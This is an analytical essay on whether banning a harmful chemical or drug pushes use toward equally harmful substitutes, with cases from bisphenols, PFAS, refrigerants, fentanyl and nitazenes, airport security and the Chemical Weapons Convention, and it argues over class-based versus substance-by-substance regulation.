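Removing lead from petrol and paint is among the clearest successes. Bennett and colleagues credit the American bans with lowering the level of lead in the population's blood, which doctors had measured directly for decades. They also cite a 2009 analysis estimating that each dollar spent on reducing lead exposure yields between 17 and 221 dollars in benefits.

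Refiners replaced lead in petrol with other ways of raising octane, and paint makers replaced white lead with titanium dioxide. None of the main substitutes was chemically related to lead, and none has caused comparable damage to children's brains. One petrol substitute, MTBE, contaminated groundwater in the United States, and lead in old paint and pipes continues to harm children, but replacing lead was still an enormous improvement.

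### Same harm, different harm, unknown harm

These histories call for different explanations, depending on how the successor's harm compares with the one that prompted the control:

| Original and successor | Harm that prompted the control | Harm of the successor | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| decaBDE to DBDPE | Persistence and build-up in living things | Persistence and build-up in living things | Same |
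| PFOS to PFHxS | Persistence, build-up and toxicity | Persistence, build-up and toxicity | Same |
| Methylene chloride to n-hexane | Pollution | Nerve damage | Different |
| CFCs to HFCs | Ozone depletion | Warming, though less than before | Different |
| PFOA to GenX | Persistence, build-up and toxicity | Persistence and mobility in water; toxicity less well known | Partly unknown |
| Phthalates to newer plasticisers | Hormone disruption | Little tested | Unknown |

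The last row concerns chemicals that soften plastic. The United States banned eight phthalates from children's products in 2017, and manufacturers replaced them with substances such as DINCH. Morales-Grahl and colleagues report that DINCH does not seem to mimic oestrogen or male hormones but can interfere with the production of steroid hormones. There is still little research on DINCH, so it is too early to call this substitution a failure or a success.

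A shared chemical structure can be a warning of the first kind of failure, as it was with BPS. It is little help with n-hexane, whose structure is nothing like methylene chloride's. That failure comes from judging a substitute only on the harm that made the original unacceptable. Dosunmu and colleagues call the result burden-shifting and consider it one of the main causes of regrettable substitution.

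### When does a ban backfire?

A substitute can be harmful without making the ban a mistake. The ban has to be compared with leaving the original on the market, and a simple calculation needs three quantities:

- s is the share of the old use that moves to the near-equivalent;
- r is the harm that a given amount of the near-equivalent causes, divided by the harm from the same amount of the original;
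- k is the amount of the near-equivalent needed to do the job, divided by the amount of the original.

The harm that remains, as a fraction of the original harm, is then

remaining harm = s × r × k

The ban backfires only if s × r × k exceeds 1. This assumes that the rest of the old use disappears or moves to something harmless. If exemptions or evasion let some of the old use continue, that share must be added to the total. Since s cannot exceed 1, a backfire of this kind requires r × k to be greater than 1, meaning the substitute must do more damage than the original for the same job. If the substitute is equally harmful, the money spent on switching is wasted, but health is no worse.

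Growth in the market should not count towards k unless the substitution caused it. The world uses far more air conditioning now than in 1987, and much of that growth would have happened with CFCs too. If HFC-134a replaced all CFC-12, the switch would increase warming only if companies used more than seven and a half times as much HFC-134a as CFC-12 for the same cooling. For ozone depletion r is zero, so no value of k could make the ban backfire.

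Bisphenols show how much depends on r. Suppose, for illustration, that harm were exactly proportional to oestrogenic potency. Rochester and Bolden's average potencies were 0.32 for BPS and 1.07 for BPF. Paper contains a similar proportion of developer whichever one the mill uses, so k is about 1. In 2019, sales of BPS receipt paper rose by three-quarters as much as sales of BPA receipt paper fell, which suggests a value of three-quarters for s. No such figure exists for BPF, so using three-quarters there is hypothetical.

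| Substitute and potency relative to BPA | Remaining "harm" if all use moves | Remaining "harm" if three-quarters moves |
|---|---|---|
| BPS, average (0.32) | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| BPS, highest result (0.90) | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| BPF, median (0.64) | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| BPF, average (1.07) | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| BPF, highest result (4.83) | 4.83 | 3.62 |

On these assumptions, the move to BPS removes about three-quarters of the original harm. A complete move to BPF increases the harm by 7 per cent if the average is right and reduces it by 36 per cent if the median is right. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?*, a paper on bisphenol safety, cites the same averages as a sign that neither substitute is safer, since both are within the same order of magnitude as BPA. But figures of the same order of magnitude can differ threefold, and in this calculation a difference that large can determine whether a ban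 removes most of the harm or none of it.

The figures in the table are based on receptor potency and don't estimate actual harm to health. They leave out absorption and excretion, the hormonal effects that BPS has and BPA lacks, and the immune damage on which EFSA based its current limit for BPA. The true r for BPS could therefore be well below 0.32 or above 1.

The calculation is harder still when the two harms differ in kind. To find r for n-hexane, somebody would have to decide how much air pollution is as bad as one mechanic losing feeling in both hands. A total also doesn't show who is harmed. The rules on chlorinated solvents were meant to protect the public, but mechanics bore part of the resulting harm, although methylene chloride had been a danger to them too.

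### How a ban can be regrettable and still worthwhile

"Regrettable" usually implies a comparison with a better substitute that companies could have chosen, and "worthwhile" a comparison with no ban, so the same decision can be both. Suppose a regulator bans a solvent and three-quarters of its use moves, in the same amounts, to a near-equivalent that is 80 per cent as harmful. The remaining harm is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6 of the original, so the ban has prevented 40 per cent of the damage. If a water-based cleaner at a similar price would have prevented nearly all of it, most of the possible benefit has been lost. People are then right to regret the choice of solvent, even though they are better off than they would be without the ban.

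None of the four histories shows that the ban increased total harm. There is good evidence that harm fell in the case of refrigerants. Nobody has measured the harm from DBDPE, the shorter PFAS or n-hexane, and from the chemicals they replaced, well enough to tell whether total harm rose or fell.

### What delay changes

A substitute does damage until somebody discovers the problem and acts on it, so the calculation also has to account for time. Suppose a substitute is worse than the original, with a remaining harm of 1.2 a year against 1, and that after ten years regulators discover this and force a move to something much safer, with a remaining harm of 0.1 a year. Over thirty years the total harm is 10 × 1.2 plus 20 × 0.1, or 14, compared with 30 if the original had stayed in use. The first ban increased harm for the first decade but reduced the total by more than half, provided that the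 original would otherwise have stayed on sale and that the first ban helped bring about the second move. If discovery had taken 25 years, the total would have been 30.5, slightly worse than doing nothing.

Some harms take much longer to notice than others. When workers lose feeling in their legs soon after a new solvent arrives, doctors have a strong clue to the cause, and the danger of 1-bromopropane was discovered within months. A small effect on children's learning, spread over a whole population that is also exposed to many other chemicals, could go unnoticed for decades.

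Delay is more harmful when a chemical is persistent, because exposure continues after production stops. If a factory releases one unit a year of a substance that never breaks down, and regulators stop it after ten years, the amount in the environment climbs steadily to ten units and stays there. Over the thirty years from the first release, four-fifths of the total exposure comes after the factory has stopped. Bisphenols, by contrast, leave the body within hours, and most of a cashier's exposure from receipts would end soon after the shop changed its paper.

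## Do rules for whole classes of chemicals prevent bad substitutions?

A paper mill can replace BPA with BPS only if the rule on BPA doesn't cover BPS. A class-based rule is meant to prevent such substitutions by covering every substance that meets a shared definition, including those no one has studied individually. Regulators also don't have to build a separate case against each replacement, which took almost thirteen years for the flame retardant that replaced decaBDE. How well this works depends on how regulators define the class and what substitutes companies can find outside it.

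### How regulators draw a class

Most classes are based on chemical structure. Under REACH, substances can form a group if they share a functional group, if they come from or break down into similar chemicals, or if their potency changes in a regular pattern across the series. Chirsir and colleagues give polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) as an example of a group that meets all three tests. The 209 PCBs are variants of one skeleton with chlorine atoms in different places.

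Chemists can measure how similar two molecules are in structure with the Tanimoto score. A program breaks each molecule into small structural features, then divides the number of features the two share by the number found in either. If one molecule has 50 features, another has 48 and they share 44, the score is 44 / (50 + 48 − 44), or about 81 per cent. A score of 80 per cent or more usually counts as similar, according to the Environmental Health News article *Regulating chemicals by class*. Ted Schettler, of the Science and Environmental Health Network, used the score to list more than 40 bisphenols that industry should avoid. Those scoring 90 per cent or more had hazards very similar to BPA's, but the hazards were less reliably similar at lower scores.

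A regulator can also group substances by the harm they do. EFSA groups pesticides by their effects on health, whatever their structure, and adds up the risks. Maricel Maffini, a consultant who has written on chemical classes, told EHN that this protects people better, because several substances that act on the same organ can damage it whether or not they have similar structures. But a regulator can add a substance to the class only after somebody has found the harm, so untested substances are left out, as they are with a list.

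Regulators can justify rules for a whole class of persistent chemicals with much less toxicity data, because exposure continues long after anyone discovers a harm. The EU's classification law now has separate hazard categories for substances that are persistent and mobile in water, and the "very persistent, very mobile" category requires no proof of toxicity.

Finally, a rule can cover every substance that serves a particular use. The EU's list of approved substances for food plastics works roughly this way. Producers need approval for an ingredient because of its intended use, so unfamiliar molecules are not exempt.

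### Washington State's definition of a bisphenol

Washington State's Safer Products for Washington Act of 2019 requires regulators to choose groups of chemicals every five years and restrict them where safer alternatives exist. In May 2023 the Department of Ecology adopted the first rules under the act, which cover five groups. The bisphenol rules apply to drink-can linings and thermal paper.

According to EHN, the department's definition requires two phenol rings linked by a single atom. Each ring must have the hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen) that makes it a phenol, but it can also carry other attachments.

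| Substance | Atom linking the rings | Are both rings phenols? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPA | Carbon, carrying two methyl groups | Yes | Covered |
| BPS | Sulfur, carrying two oxygen atoms | Yes | Covered |
| BPF | Carbon, carrying two hydrogen atoms | Yes | Covered |
| BPAF | Carbon, carrying two fluorinated methyl groups | Yes | Covered |
| Tetramethyl bisphenol F | Carbon, carrying two hydrogen atoms | Yes | Meets the definition, but exempt |
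| BADGE | Carbon, carrying two methyl groups | No | Not covered |

BADGE, or bisphenol A diglycidyl ether, is used to make epoxy resins for can linings, glues and paints. Manufacturers make it from BPA by attaching a small reactive group to the oxygen of each hydroxyl. The rest of the BPA molecule stays intact, but neither ring is still a phenol. EHN reports that BADGE's ability to cause harm is similar to BPA's. A similarity score would also have missed it, since Schettler left BADGE off the list because it scores below 80 per cent against BPA. European food law instead restricts BADGE by name, and *Bisphenol A and its analogues* (Neri, Russo and Grumetto, 2024) gives the limit as 9 milligrams per kilogram of food for BADGE and the compounds it forms with water.

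Tetramethyl bisphenol F fits the definition, but the department exempted it because researchers had studied it extensively and found that it behaves differently in the body. Marissa Smith, a toxicologist at the department, told EHN that there was some evidence of hormonal activity but no clear connection to harm. Some other experts think it is too early to call the chemical safe.

The rules also cover a much narrower range of products than of substances. They leave out polycarbonate plastic, which accounts for most of the BPA in use, because the department prioritized canned products and workers who handle receipts. It expects to return to other products later.

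It is less clear whether the US government could copy Washington State. Samuels writes in *BPA-free Does Not Mean Bisphenol-free* that federal agencies have no authority to regulate classes of chemicals. But an EPA spokesperson told EHN that TSCA lets the agency treat a category, such as several bisphenols, as one substance. Daniel Rosenberg of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, thinks the law puts many obstacles in the way.

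### When a class turns out to be mixed

In December 2021, ECHA published a wider grouping of bisphenols that covered 148 substances. Seventeen had the generic bisphenol structure, and the others were derivatives with features in common. According to Neri and colleagues, ECHA judged that 34 of the 148 needed restriction because they might interfere with hormones, although new data could change the number.

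Those 34 make up 23 per cent of the group, so a ban on all 148 would also have covered 114 substances that ECHA had not singled out for their effects on hormones, though it suspected some of them of causing skin allergies. A ban on only the 17 with the generic structure would have missed at least half of the 34. In 2022 Germany proposed a middle option, restricting BPA together with bisphenols B, S, F and AF, but then withdrew the proposal for redrafting.

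The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, had the same difficulty with organohalogen flame retardants, a family of hundreds of substances that contain bromine, chlorine or another halogen. DecaBDE and its replacement both belong to this family. In a 2019 report, the Academies concluded that the family was too varied to assess as one class and divided it into subclasses. But they also rejected assessing the substances one at a time, which they called "unrealistic" for a family of that size.

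Dividing a class into subclasses makes the scientific claim easier to defend, but it also gives manufacturers more ways to avoid restrictions. If regulators restrict one subclass while still assessing the next, a company can switch to a chemical in the next subclass, much as it would switch from one chemical to another when regulators list them individually.

### The EU's restriction on all PFAS

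The EU's proposed restriction on PFAS is the broadest yet proposed under REACH. It covers any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom, meaning a carbon bonded to two or three fluorines (CF2 or CF3) and to no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. PFOS, PFHxS and GenX all meet this definition, so a company could no longer avoid the rule by replacing one with another. The refrigerant HFC-134a, which has one CF3 group, and bisphenol AF, which has two, also meet it.

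Estimates of the number of PFAS range from about 10,000 to 14,000, the figure in CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. Companies make and use only a little over 1,400 of them, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). If regulators restricted PFAS one at a time, the thousands not in use would be possible close substitutes.

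Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden submitted the proposal in January 2023. A consultation drew more than 5,600 responses, and the five countries revised the text in 2025. The law firm Linklaters describes the three options they considered:

- a full ban after 18 months;
- a ban after 18 months with exemptions for particular uses, most of them temporary;
- continued use under strict conditions, such as limits on emissions.

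For almost everything, the five countries chose the ban with exemptions. The exception was PFAS manufacture, which they would allow indefinitely within an emission limit.

ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026. It found that existing laws do not control the risks from PFAS and that, on scientific grounds, a full ban would be best. The committee estimated that a full ban would cut emissions by 96 per cent over 30 years and a ban with exemptions by 76 per cent, a difference of 700,000 tonnes. These figures imply emissions of about 3.5 million tonnes with no restriction, 840,000 with exemptions and 140,000 under a full ban, so a ban with exemptions would leave six times as much pollution as a full ban. If governments grant exemptions anyway, the committee wants companies to monitor and report emissions, label products and draw up plans for managing PFAS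 at each site.

The Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis, which weighs costs and benefits, published a draft opinion later that month. It agreed that PFAS should be restricted as a group but thought a full ban would probably be disproportionate. Exempt uses would get either five or twelve years on top of the initial 18 months. Weizman (2026) reported in *EU shouldn’t ban forever chemicals just yet, watchdog says* that products with temporary exemptions would include pacemakers, catheters, heat pumps, air conditioners and car parts. If the restriction took effect in mid-2027, the longest standard exemptions would end around the start of 2041.

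The economic committee did not think a lack of alternatives was enough to justify an exemption. It also wanted to weigh how much PFAS a use releases and what those releases will cost society, and it was willing to accept somewhat worse performance if the product would still be safe and work. But it lacked the data to apply these tests to many uses, and it could not confirm that the restriction as a whole was proportionate. Both committees rejected a proposed exception for PFAS that supposedly degrade completely.

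The committee completed ECHA's scientific evaluation when it adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The committee again supported a ban with specific exemptions, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026). The proposal has not yet made any PFAS illegal. The European Commission still has to write the legal text, which is due in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). A committee of member states will then consider the text, and the European Parliament and the Council can still block it.

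### Checking the substitute, or doing without

Even a well-defined class doesn't stop companies from switching to a harmful substance outside it. EHN notes that dozens of the known substitutes for bisphenols are made from styrene or acrylonitrile, which are also harmful. Regulators have two other remedies for this problem, both of which can work alongside a class-based rule.

The first method is to assess the alternatives before anyone switches. An assessor identifies what the substance is used for and looks for every other way to do that job, including a different design or no chemical at all. The assessor then compares the candidates on many kinds of harm, not just the one that made the original unacceptable, and then on exposure, performance and cost. For brake cleaner, this would have identified the known nerve damage from n-hexane before mechanics started spraying it. The method is much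 weaker when nobody has tested a candidate, because an unstudied substance will look safer than a well-studied one unless the assessor counts missing data against it.

Washington's law requires this step, since the state can restrict a use only after identifying an available, safer alternative. Industry won this condition as a concession, and it means the harmful substance stays legal if nobody develops a safer alternative.

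The other remedy is to allow only essential uses. Governments adopted such a test under the Montreal Protocol in 1992. A use counted as essential if it was necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society, and no feasible and acceptable alternative existed. Under this test, CFC propellants were allowed for years in asthma inhalers but not in hairsprays.

Some non-essential uses of a chemical may not need a substitute at all. Skiers can accept slightly slower skis, so a ban on PFAS in ski wax need not lead to the use of another fluorine compound. Losing performance would matter more in a pacemaker. Linklaters reports broad agreement among the EU institutions on phasing out PFAS except in essential uses, but the economic committee applies a slightly different test, which weighs costs against emissions. An unimportant use might therefore qualify for an exemption because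 it releases little PFAS and would be expensive to replace.

### The case against class-based rules

Chemical manufacturers object that members of a class can differ greatly in hazard. Tom Flanagin of the American Chemistry Council, their US trade association, told EHN that regulation by class is "neither scientifically accurate, nor appropriate". The council is more open to regulating smaller groups of chemicals with similar physical, chemical and biological properties. ECHA's bisphenol figures and the example of tetramethyl bisphenol F lend the objection some support.

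Supporters reply that a class-based rule can exempt a member once there is good evidence that it is safer, as Washington did. They also point out that regulating one substance at a time assumes that a close chemical relative should stay on sale until someone proves it harmful. That assumption is hard to defend as the more scientific starting point, given how often close relatives have shared a hazard. The objection is also weaker for PFAS than for bisphenols, because the case for restricting PFAS rests largely on persistence, which varies much less across the class than toxicity does.

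Industry's other main worry is the loss of useful substances. Flanagin says overly broad rules could threaten products such as semiconductors, aircraft, solar panels, batteries, medical devices and life-saving drugs. Rosenberg proposes letting critical uses continue and restricting the rest. That works only if regulators know which uses are critical, and the PFAS proposal shows how easily they can miss some. The five countries added eight sectors in their 2025 revision, including seals, machinery, military equipment and pharmaceutical packaging. The economic committee had no time to evaluate these sectors fully, so it recommended a temporary exemption for every use in them.

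A different criticism of blanket exemptions like that one is that exemptions bring back regulation by list. A ban with dozens of separately negotiated exceptions takes as long to write as a list, and companies with good lawyers may get the best terms. The risk committee's figures show how much the exceptions can add to emissions.

A list of permitted uses works differently from a list of prohibited substances. If a chemist invents a new PFAS, a substance-by-substance rule leaves it legal until regulators build a case against it. The class-based rule bans it from the start unless it goes into an exempt use, and the company has to argue for any new exemption. Temporary exemptions also lapse without anyone having to prove fresh harm. This advantage depends on governments not renewing exemptions every time an industry says it needs more time.

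### The REACH reform that the Commission dropped

The Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH as part of a broader chemicals strategy. It postponed the revision several times, and in September 2025 its internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version. On 27 April 2026, the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision. She said it would be wrong to reopen the law when companies need legal certainty and predictability, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

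The Commission plans to simplify REACH by amending its technical annexes, which it can do without the full legislative process. A duty to register polymers no longer appears to be under consideration. The Commission could still require more safety data on substances sold in small quantities, which would help fill some of the gaps that make unlisted substitutes hard to judge.

Industry groups, including Europe's Cefic and Germany's VCI, had warned about their competitiveness and welcomed the decision. Campaigners opposed it. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 93 meetings between members of the Commission and industry, and 14 with civil society.

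Dropping the revision does not stop the PFAS restriction, which uses powers already in REACH. Other class-based rules are moving slowly under the same powers. In 2022 the Commission published a plan to restrict groups of hazardous chemicals, including flame retardants and bisphenols. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, and the European Environmental Bureau later reviewed the plan's 22 files and found that nearly two-thirds were effectively stalled.

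### Do class-based rules work in practice?

There is very little direct evidence on this. A class-based rule prevents switches within the class almost by definition, if someone enforces it. Enforcement is uncertain in Europe, where the European Court of Auditors found that a third of member states do not check compliance with existing PFAS restrictions. It is harder to establish what companies use instead and whether it is any safer.

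Chirsir and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol and the Stockholm Convention as successes for regulation by group. The Montreal Protocol covers more than 100 substances that damage the ozone layer, which is now recovering. But governments added families of chemicals in stages, which gave industry time to move from CFCs to HCFCs. The HFCs that followed were left out because the class was defined by ozone depletion. The protocol is good evidence that controlling a whole group can reduce the harm that defines it, but substitutes outside the group can still cause other harms.

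Dioxins and PCBs, two other groups that governments regulate as classes, are less informative about whether class rules prevent bad substitutions. Nobody makes dioxins on purpose, so there is no demand for a substitute. Manufacturers sold PCBs as mixtures, so replacing one PCB with another would have been impractical even without a class rule.

Receipt paper offers a closer comparison, but Switzerland banned two named bisphenols rather than the whole class, and by 2021 Germany's receipt paper had moved away from bisphenols almost as far as Switzerland's without such a ban. Washington's rules would be a better test because they cover the whole class, but they are too recent to have produced much evidence. Repeating ECHA's market survey in Washington, and in a state that restricts only BPA or no bisphenols, would show which color developers the paper mills chose. Toxicologists would then have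 to test those chemicals for more than their resemblance to BPA.

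## When people want to evade a control, does harm move elsewhere?

The paper mills that replaced BPA with BPS wanted to keep selling receipt paper legally. Hijackers and drug dealers, by contrast, either want the harm itself or make money by getting around the ban, so they have a strong reason to look for gaps. Researchers have measured how much a control on one method pushes people to another in terrorism, ordinary crime and drug markets, and the results vary widely.

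One way to compare them is with a ratio:

displacement ratio = rise in other harm ÷ fall in the targeted harm

The ratio includes only changes that the control caused. A ratio of 0 means no displacement, between 0 and 1 means partial displacement, 1 means full displacement, and above 1 means the control has backfired. The ratio is negative when the other harm falls too, which is called diffusion of benefits.

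### Metal detectors and hijackings

American airports installed metal detectors and began screening all passengers in the early 1970s, after a wave of hijackings. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined what transnational terrorists did next, using quarterly counts of each type of attack from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model, a vector autoregression, predicts the count for each type of attack from earlier counts of all types. They added terms for the start dates of six policies to see whether attacks then departed from the expected pattern. The method can separate a policy's effect from existing trends, but not from the effect of another event at the same time.

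Hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell after the metal detectors arrived. But kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which terrorists held hostages in a building all increased. Fortifying embassies had a similar long-run result, with fewer sieges and more assassinations.

A 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices, reports that on average hijackings fell by about 6.25 per unit of time while other attacks rose by about 6.8, or about 1.1 more attacks of other kinds for each hijacking avoided. The combined effect on all attacks was not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with full displacement but also with a modest net gain or loss. Four of the five studies also drew on the same two decades, so they are less independent than they appear.

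Counting attacks also gives a hijacking that ends peacefully the same weight as an assassination. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists turned from attacking facilities to attacking people, there may have been fewer incidents but more human suffering.

This is some of the best evidence of displacement among people who intend harm, but there is little else to check it against. Public Safety Canada, summarising the 2006 review, notes that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism. Another limit is that the findings are about terrorists, and many hijackers of the period were not terrorists. Someone who hijacked a plane to get to Cuba had no reason to turn to assassination instead. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, included hijackers with various motives and found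 that new attempts became less likely once airports had metal detectors and police at checkpoints.

### Crime prevention in particular places

Criminologists have much more data. Many police forces and councils use "situational" crime prevention, which makes crime harder or riskier in a particular setting, for example with better locks, lighting or cameras. Critics have long objected that this just moves the crime somewhere nearby.

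Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, tested this objection against 102 evaluations of such projects. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of them and diffusion of benefits in 27 per cent, while nearly half showed neither. Thirteen studies had enough data to estimate the overall effect. In these, when crime moved to another place, it rose there by less on average than it fell in the target area, so the projects still prevented crime.

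The percentages are only a rough guide. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers coded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. This is a looser standard than showing that the project caused the change. The 26 per cent figure is also a share of observations, not the share of crime that moved, and each observation counts equally however many crimes it covers.

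A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, looked at 43 studies of projects in larger areas, where offenders who move a few streets away would still show up in the data. It also found that displacement was uncommon.

These reviews are strong evidence that crime does not always move. They are less informative about lists of banned items, because criminologists have mostly looked for displacement to nearby places. If a car thief responds to better locks by taking up card fraud, crime figures for the neighbouring streets will not show it. A ban on a named drug encourages this kind of change in method.

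### Banning drugs one at a time

The US Controlled Substances Act restricts drugs by placing them in five schedules. To add a drug by the ordinary administrative route, health officials first assess it on eight factors, including its potential for abuse and its risk to public health. Traffickers can bring out a slightly different drug faster than officials can complete this process. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) reports that officials and members of Congress have compared the process to whack-a-mole.

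Since 1986, American prosecutors have been able to treat an unlisted drug as a listed one if the two are substantially similar in structure and effects. They have to prove the similarity again in every case, usually with expert witnesses, and juries can disagree about the same substance.

In February 2018, the U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) temporarily put a whole class of relatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller, into Schedule I. The class may include thousands of substances that nobody has yet made. Congress made the control permanent with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025). Fentanyl itself remains in Schedule II because doctors prescribe it.

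Most of the apparent fall in reports of fentanyl relatives around the time of the 2018 order came from a change in which drugs were counted. Forensic laboratory reports of relatives that were not listed by name fell from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. But the DEA had listed 11 of these drugs individually shortly before the order, which removed them from the later count. They accounted for 5,065 reports in 2018 and 2019. Including them brings the later total to 5,852, a fall of only about 17 per cent.

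There is better evidence that the order discouraged traffickers from inventing new variants. The DEA identified 26 new fentanyl variants in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the following 30 months. Those 12 were also rare. One drug from the earlier group accounted for more than four times as many laboratory reports as all 12 combined. GAO did not try to establish what caused the decline, partly because China introduced a similar control in 2019.

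### China's fentanyl ban

China was the main source of the fentanyl that Americans bought by post. It first banned 25 variants individually, and American seizures of a variant fell after China banned it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs, keeping promise to Trump* (2019). In May 2019 China banned the whole class.

American customs officers made 352 seizures of fentanyl and related drugs arriving from China in the 2018 fiscal year, but only 10 in the first ten months of fiscal 2020. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. Brookings' *China and synthetic drugs* reports that Chinese traders had switched to selling ingredients to Mexican cartels. The ban cannot explain the whole change, because seizures from China were already falling and Mexican production was already growing before it took effect. Seizures also depend on where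 officers look and how well they can detect the drug.

In *Stopping the flow*, Noland, Contreras and Rengifo-Keller (2025) tried to isolate the effect of China's 2019 fentanyl ban on deaths. They used street prices to estimate how far the ban restricted supply, and then estimated how prices affected overdoses. They concluded that fentanyl became more expensive for a time and that deaths from fentanyl overdoses were about a quarter lower for three to five months. Without the ban, as many as 947 more Americans would have died, according to The Star's *China’s 2019 fentanyl embargo led to drop in US overdoses, study finds* (2025).

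The effect faded as supply moved to Mexico. When China suspended cooperation on drugs in 2022, the researchers found no significant change in American supply or use, which suggests that the trade no longer depended on direct shipments from China. Displacement may eventually have been almost complete, but the delay still saved lives.

American fentanyl deaths later fell from about 76,000 in 2023 to 48,000 in 2024. Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026) describes research that links the fall to a supply shock, since the drug's purity dropped at about the same time. Liu (2026), in testimony to Congress, warned against treating China's role as settled. Chinese controls on ingredients may have contributed, but so may wider access to treatment and to naloxone, which reverses overdoses.

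### Britain's ban on any psychoactive substance

The United Kingdom went beyond banning families of drugs. Shops were openly selling "legal highs", new drugs that imitated banned ones, and makers replaced each one as Parliament outlawed it. Since May 2016, the Psychoactive Substances Act has banned the supply of any psychoactive substance for human consumption unless it is exempt. The older drug laws, which list individual substances and families of substances and carry heavier penalties, remain in force.

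The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared the situation before and after the Act:

| Measure (new psychoactive substances) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users in England and Wales who last got them from a shop | 25% | 13% |
| Users in England and Wales who last got them from a stranger | 2% | 8% |
| Adults in treatment for them in English prisons and other secure settings | 3,609 | 4,816 |
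| Annual deaths in England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
| Annual deaths in Scotland | 125 | 304 |

The survey behind the first two rows also began to include nitrous oxide after the Act, so those figures are not exactly comparable. Open sales largely ended, and police identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs, but street dealers took over much of the trade. Use among adults fell considerably, mainly among people aged 16 to 24. The Act is the likely reason, according to the review, because overall drug use did not fall in the same way. In prisons, use stayed high or increased.

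The government also wanted the Act to end the "cat and mouse" contest with drug designers, but it appears to have failed at this, because new substances kept appearing. The Home Office suggests that designers still gain by avoiding the heavier penalties under the older laws, or are mainly trying to evade other countries' laws. The review could not tell whether total drug use or total harm had fallen, because it had too little evidence on what former users took instead.

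*Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) tracked drugs found in people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland from 2007 to 2022. Britain usually banned a substance before China did, but detections tended to fall only after the Chinese ban. The clearest case is synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis. China banned many families of them in 2021, and detections fell from 112 that year to 14 the next. The researchers did no formal statistical tests and caution that other market changes may have contributed.

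They also suggest that users of new stimulants went back to cocaine after the British Act, and that this may have led to deaths. Some users probably did switch, but this is unlikely to explain most of the increase in cocaine deaths. Annual detections of new stimulants fell by about 70 from their 2015 peak, while cocaine detections rose by almost 1,300 between 2015 and 2022. Cocaine detections had also more than doubled in the five years before the Act.

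### The arrival of nitazenes

Nitazenes are potent opioids from a different chemical family than fentanyl, so bans on the fentanyl class do not cover them. Drug company chemists first made them in the 1950s, but doctors never used them. According to the review *Nitazenes*, the first to spread widely on the illegal market appeared in Europe and North America in 2019, the year of China's fentanyl ban.

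The spread of nitazenes after class bans on fentanyl relatives looks like industry's move from CFCs, a controlled family, to HFCs, which the rules did not cover. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)*, a study of Australian deaths, describes the class bans as "associated with" the rise of other synthetic opioids. But the timing does not show that traffickers would have ignored nitazenes without the bans. Rock and colleagues link the spread of nitazenes in Britain in 2023 to a shortage of Afghan heroin as well as to restrictions on fentanyl relatives.

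There is more direct evidence of substitution within the nitazene family. China listed some nitazenes individually in July 2024, and officials then found people using unlisted substitutes, China Daily reported. China banned the whole class from 1 July 2025. Britain had done so in January, according to the United Nations drugs office (UNODC, 2025). It is too early to tell from death figures whether these bans have worked.

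### A ban based on purpose

The main prohibition in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers toxic chemicals whether or not they are on a list. It treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the chemical is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. An attacker therefore cannot escape the prohibition by switching to an unlisted poison.

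The treaty also has three schedules of named chemicals and chemical families. They determine what governments must declare and what international inspectors routinely check, but they do not define what counts as a weapon. The rules are strictest for chemicals with little peaceful use. Inspectors cannot monitor every toxic chemical in world trade, and intentions are hard to observe, so they need a list to decide where to look.

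In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Using it as a weapon was already illegal, but Novichoks were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, so a laboratory making small amounts had no routine duty to declare them. To close this gap, governments extended the schedules in 2019, for the first time in the treaty's history. The additions took effect in June 2020 and brought these agents under the declaration and inspection rules.

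Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and surrendered its declared stockpile. International investigators later found that attackers there had used chlorine as a weapon from 2014. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's schedules because it has so many ordinary uses. The treaty's purpose-based ban still made the attacks a clear violation, but it did not stop them. The attacks don't prove that the schedules caused a switch to chlorine, since attackers also used sarin, a listed nerve agent, in 2017.

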